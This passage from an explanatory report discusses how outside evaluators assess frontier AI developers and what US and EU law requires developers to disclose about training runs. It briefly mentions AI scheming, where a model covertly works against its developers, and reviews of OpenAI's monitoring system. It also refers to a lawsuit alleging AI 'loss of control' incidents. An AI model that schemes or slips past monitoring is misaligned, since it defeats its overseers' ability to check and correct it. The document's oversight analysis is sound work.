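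Anthropic responded that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and what to publish, but it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

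Anthropic concedes a good deal in its reply, because a right to approve a report is editorial control. If Anthropic counts Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as a new firm, Faculty will need Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI's reply is better for readers, but what evaluators can publish depends heavily on what OpenAI considers confidential. A contract seen by Reuters bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. That ban could easily cover the start date of an unannounced training run.

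The companies have a serious case for confidentiality. They worry that an assessor who has worked inside one company could carry its methods to a rival. They are also considering large share sales, and technology companies usually forbid contractors to disclose confidential information. Sometimes an assessor needs the information that a company most wants to protect. For instance, a description of a new training method could help readers judge a model's risks but also help a competitor copy the method.

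*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators need privacy too, for example to keep their test questions from developers. Assessors likewise need to keep private their choice of which training segments to rerun.

Practical precautions can prevent some leaks. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August, OpenAI escorted them and issued devices that stayed on the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. These measures limit what assessors can take out of the building but give OpenAI no say over their conclusions.

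Reuters describes another proposal that would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This could be a problem because there are so few qualified assessors. METR assessed Anthropic in October and signed with OpenAI in November. If the rule applied to whole organisations, METR might have to choose between them, and nobody could compare the two companies from the inside.

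OpenAI's disclosure terms have improved since the summer. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the monitoring review, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the assessors couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. Under the November agreement, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Readers who know that key evidence is missing can give a conclusion less weight, but they can't do this if the redactions are secret.

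An assessor can also hold back without any instruction from the company. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They deserve credit for admitting this, but the worry makes their report slightly weaker evidence where it favours OpenAI.

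More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September asking that evaluators have, at minimum, independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. AI companies can ignore the letter because evaluators can't work without the companies' permission.

### Turning access into evidence

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a way for assessments to reach definite answers. The developer states its safety claims, and the assessors try to verify or falsify them and report publicly. Apollo designed this to study *scheming*, in which an AI model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they didn't intend. In the OpenAI pilot, one of the four claims is that training did not give models an incentive to scheme.

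The same design would suit a dated claim about training, such as the day pretraining ended. An assessor could check the claim against the final checkpoint and its hash, then publish a verdict of supported, refuted or impossible to assess. Competitors would learn a date but nothing about the model's data or design. Some companies would still object, because a rival could use the date to time its own release.

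Apollo's rules about interviews would complicate a check like this. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a run had gone back to an old checkpoint in October, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or evidence of the restart in the training records before publishing it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. That refusal would suggest a problem if OpenAI usually confirmed good news.

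Access also doesn't guarantee that an assessor sees complete records. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but spent six days there over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report from incomplete records.

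Their separate review of the monitoring system may have overlapped with OpenAI's two-week pause that summer, but it provides no evidence about the pause because it covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July.

The timing of an assessment matters for similar reasons. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, envisages developers engaging assessors when, and in as much depth as, is most likely to give useful results. This makes sense for testing a new model before release, but when the aim is to check a schedule, it lets the company under scrutiny choose the day of the inspection. A four-month stay like Apollo's could cover a whole 78-day training run, but only if the run fell within those months and the agreement included it.

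*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. This would be a big improvement on occasional visits but still slow for tracking a schedule, because readers might not learn of an 11-day pause until almost three months after it ended. The paper recommends starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment (whether models do what their developers intend), and it does not list compute use among these starting areas.

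Apollo Research has proposed a broader review that would come closer to tracking a run. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing only the finished model is inadequate, partly because a model can cause harm inside the company long before its release. Apollo therefore wants third parties to conduct *training-run assessments*, which would examine intermediate checkpoints, training data, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. These would cover post-training, the part of a run that outsiders find hardest to date. An assessor with this access would need little besides the job logs to work out when each stage began and ended.

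A date would also be one of the easier things to assess. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings in which researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, thinks evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Checking when a training run ended doesn't have that problem, because the answer doesn't depend on how the model would behave in other settings. A developer could have an assessor check one such claim with little extra work.

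### What the law obliges developers to report

A legal duty has the advantage that the developer can't withdraw it after an unwelcome finding. The main rules on large training runs use compute as their threshold, so they appear at first to be just what a schedule checker needs:

| Rule | Compute threshold | What the developer must report | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP in total | That the model meets the threshold | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of knowing that it will | European Commission |
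| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Information about each new model; serious safety incidents | At release; within 15 days for most incidents | The public; the state's emergency office |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Similar safety information and incidents | Within 72 hours for incidents | A new state office |
| US rule proposed in 2024, not in force | 10²⁶ operations, or a very large cluster | Current activity and plans for the next six months | Every quarter | US Commerce Department |

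None of the three laws in the table requires a developer to report how much of a run is complete or to give public notice when a run starts, pauses or ends.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act comes closest. In the earlier example of a 10²⁷ FLOP run lasting 78 days, the model would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 19 hours. If the developer hadn't known this in advance, the notice would be due by about day 15. The developer would not have to send another notice when the run was 60% complete or when it ended.

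The notice might also arrive before the training run starts. A developer has to plan the computing for a large model in advance, so it usually knows beforehand the model will pass the threshold, and the two-week notice period starts once it knows. An official who receives the notice can therefore conclude only that the developer is training a large model or expects to.

The Act requires developers to keep more detailed technical documentation, including the total FLOP and the training time, which the Commission's AI Office can ask to see. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An official could use these powers to check a claim about a finished run, but the public would not normally see the records. The duties apply to companies that put models on the European market, so they may not apply to a model that a company keeps internal.

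California's law applies once a developer starts training a model that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations, but the developer doesn't have to announce that it has started. Its main reports are due when it releases the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Those summaries might mention a model in training, but the law doesn't require them to include its schedule.

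The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A false claim to have paused training for safety reasons might break this rule, because a pause is arguably a way of managing such a risk, but a false launch date would not. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Someone would first have to discover that the claim was false, and the law doesn't require developers to share the logs that would reveal this with anyone outside the company.

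A lawsuit might force a company to disclose such records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, with the state's attorney general alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case depends on what OpenAI's models were doing on certain days, the court could order the company to hand over training logs, though much of the material might stay sealed.

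New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but allows less time to report an incident. Illinois SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. An auditor could help verify a developer's schedule if the developer had made a dated commitment, such as a promise to stop training until a safeguard was ready, and the audit covered that commitment. Other bills, such as the FRONTIER Act, are still pending.

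The 2024 proposal would have been much more useful. Under an order from President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ operations, including runs they planned to start within six months. The bureau could send questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer. It could also have compared one quarter's plans with the next quarter's activity, much as anyone can compare editions of Form 860M. Even a 78-day run that started and finished between two reports should have appeared in the first as a plan and in the second as a completed run.

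The proposal would also have required companies to report any cluster with fast enough internal connections and a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,500 H100s at 8-bit speed. A single Abilene building, at about 127,000 H100-equivalents, would have been well over that threshold. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the rule became final. Even if the rule had taken effect, companies' answers would have been confidential, so only officials could have used them to check a public promise.

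EU energy law requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report figures such as their energy consumption each year. These reports could show officials that a site opened but drew far less power than its owner promised. They cover past operation rather than planned opening dates, and the EU publishes only combined totals, so outsiders can't look up a particular site.
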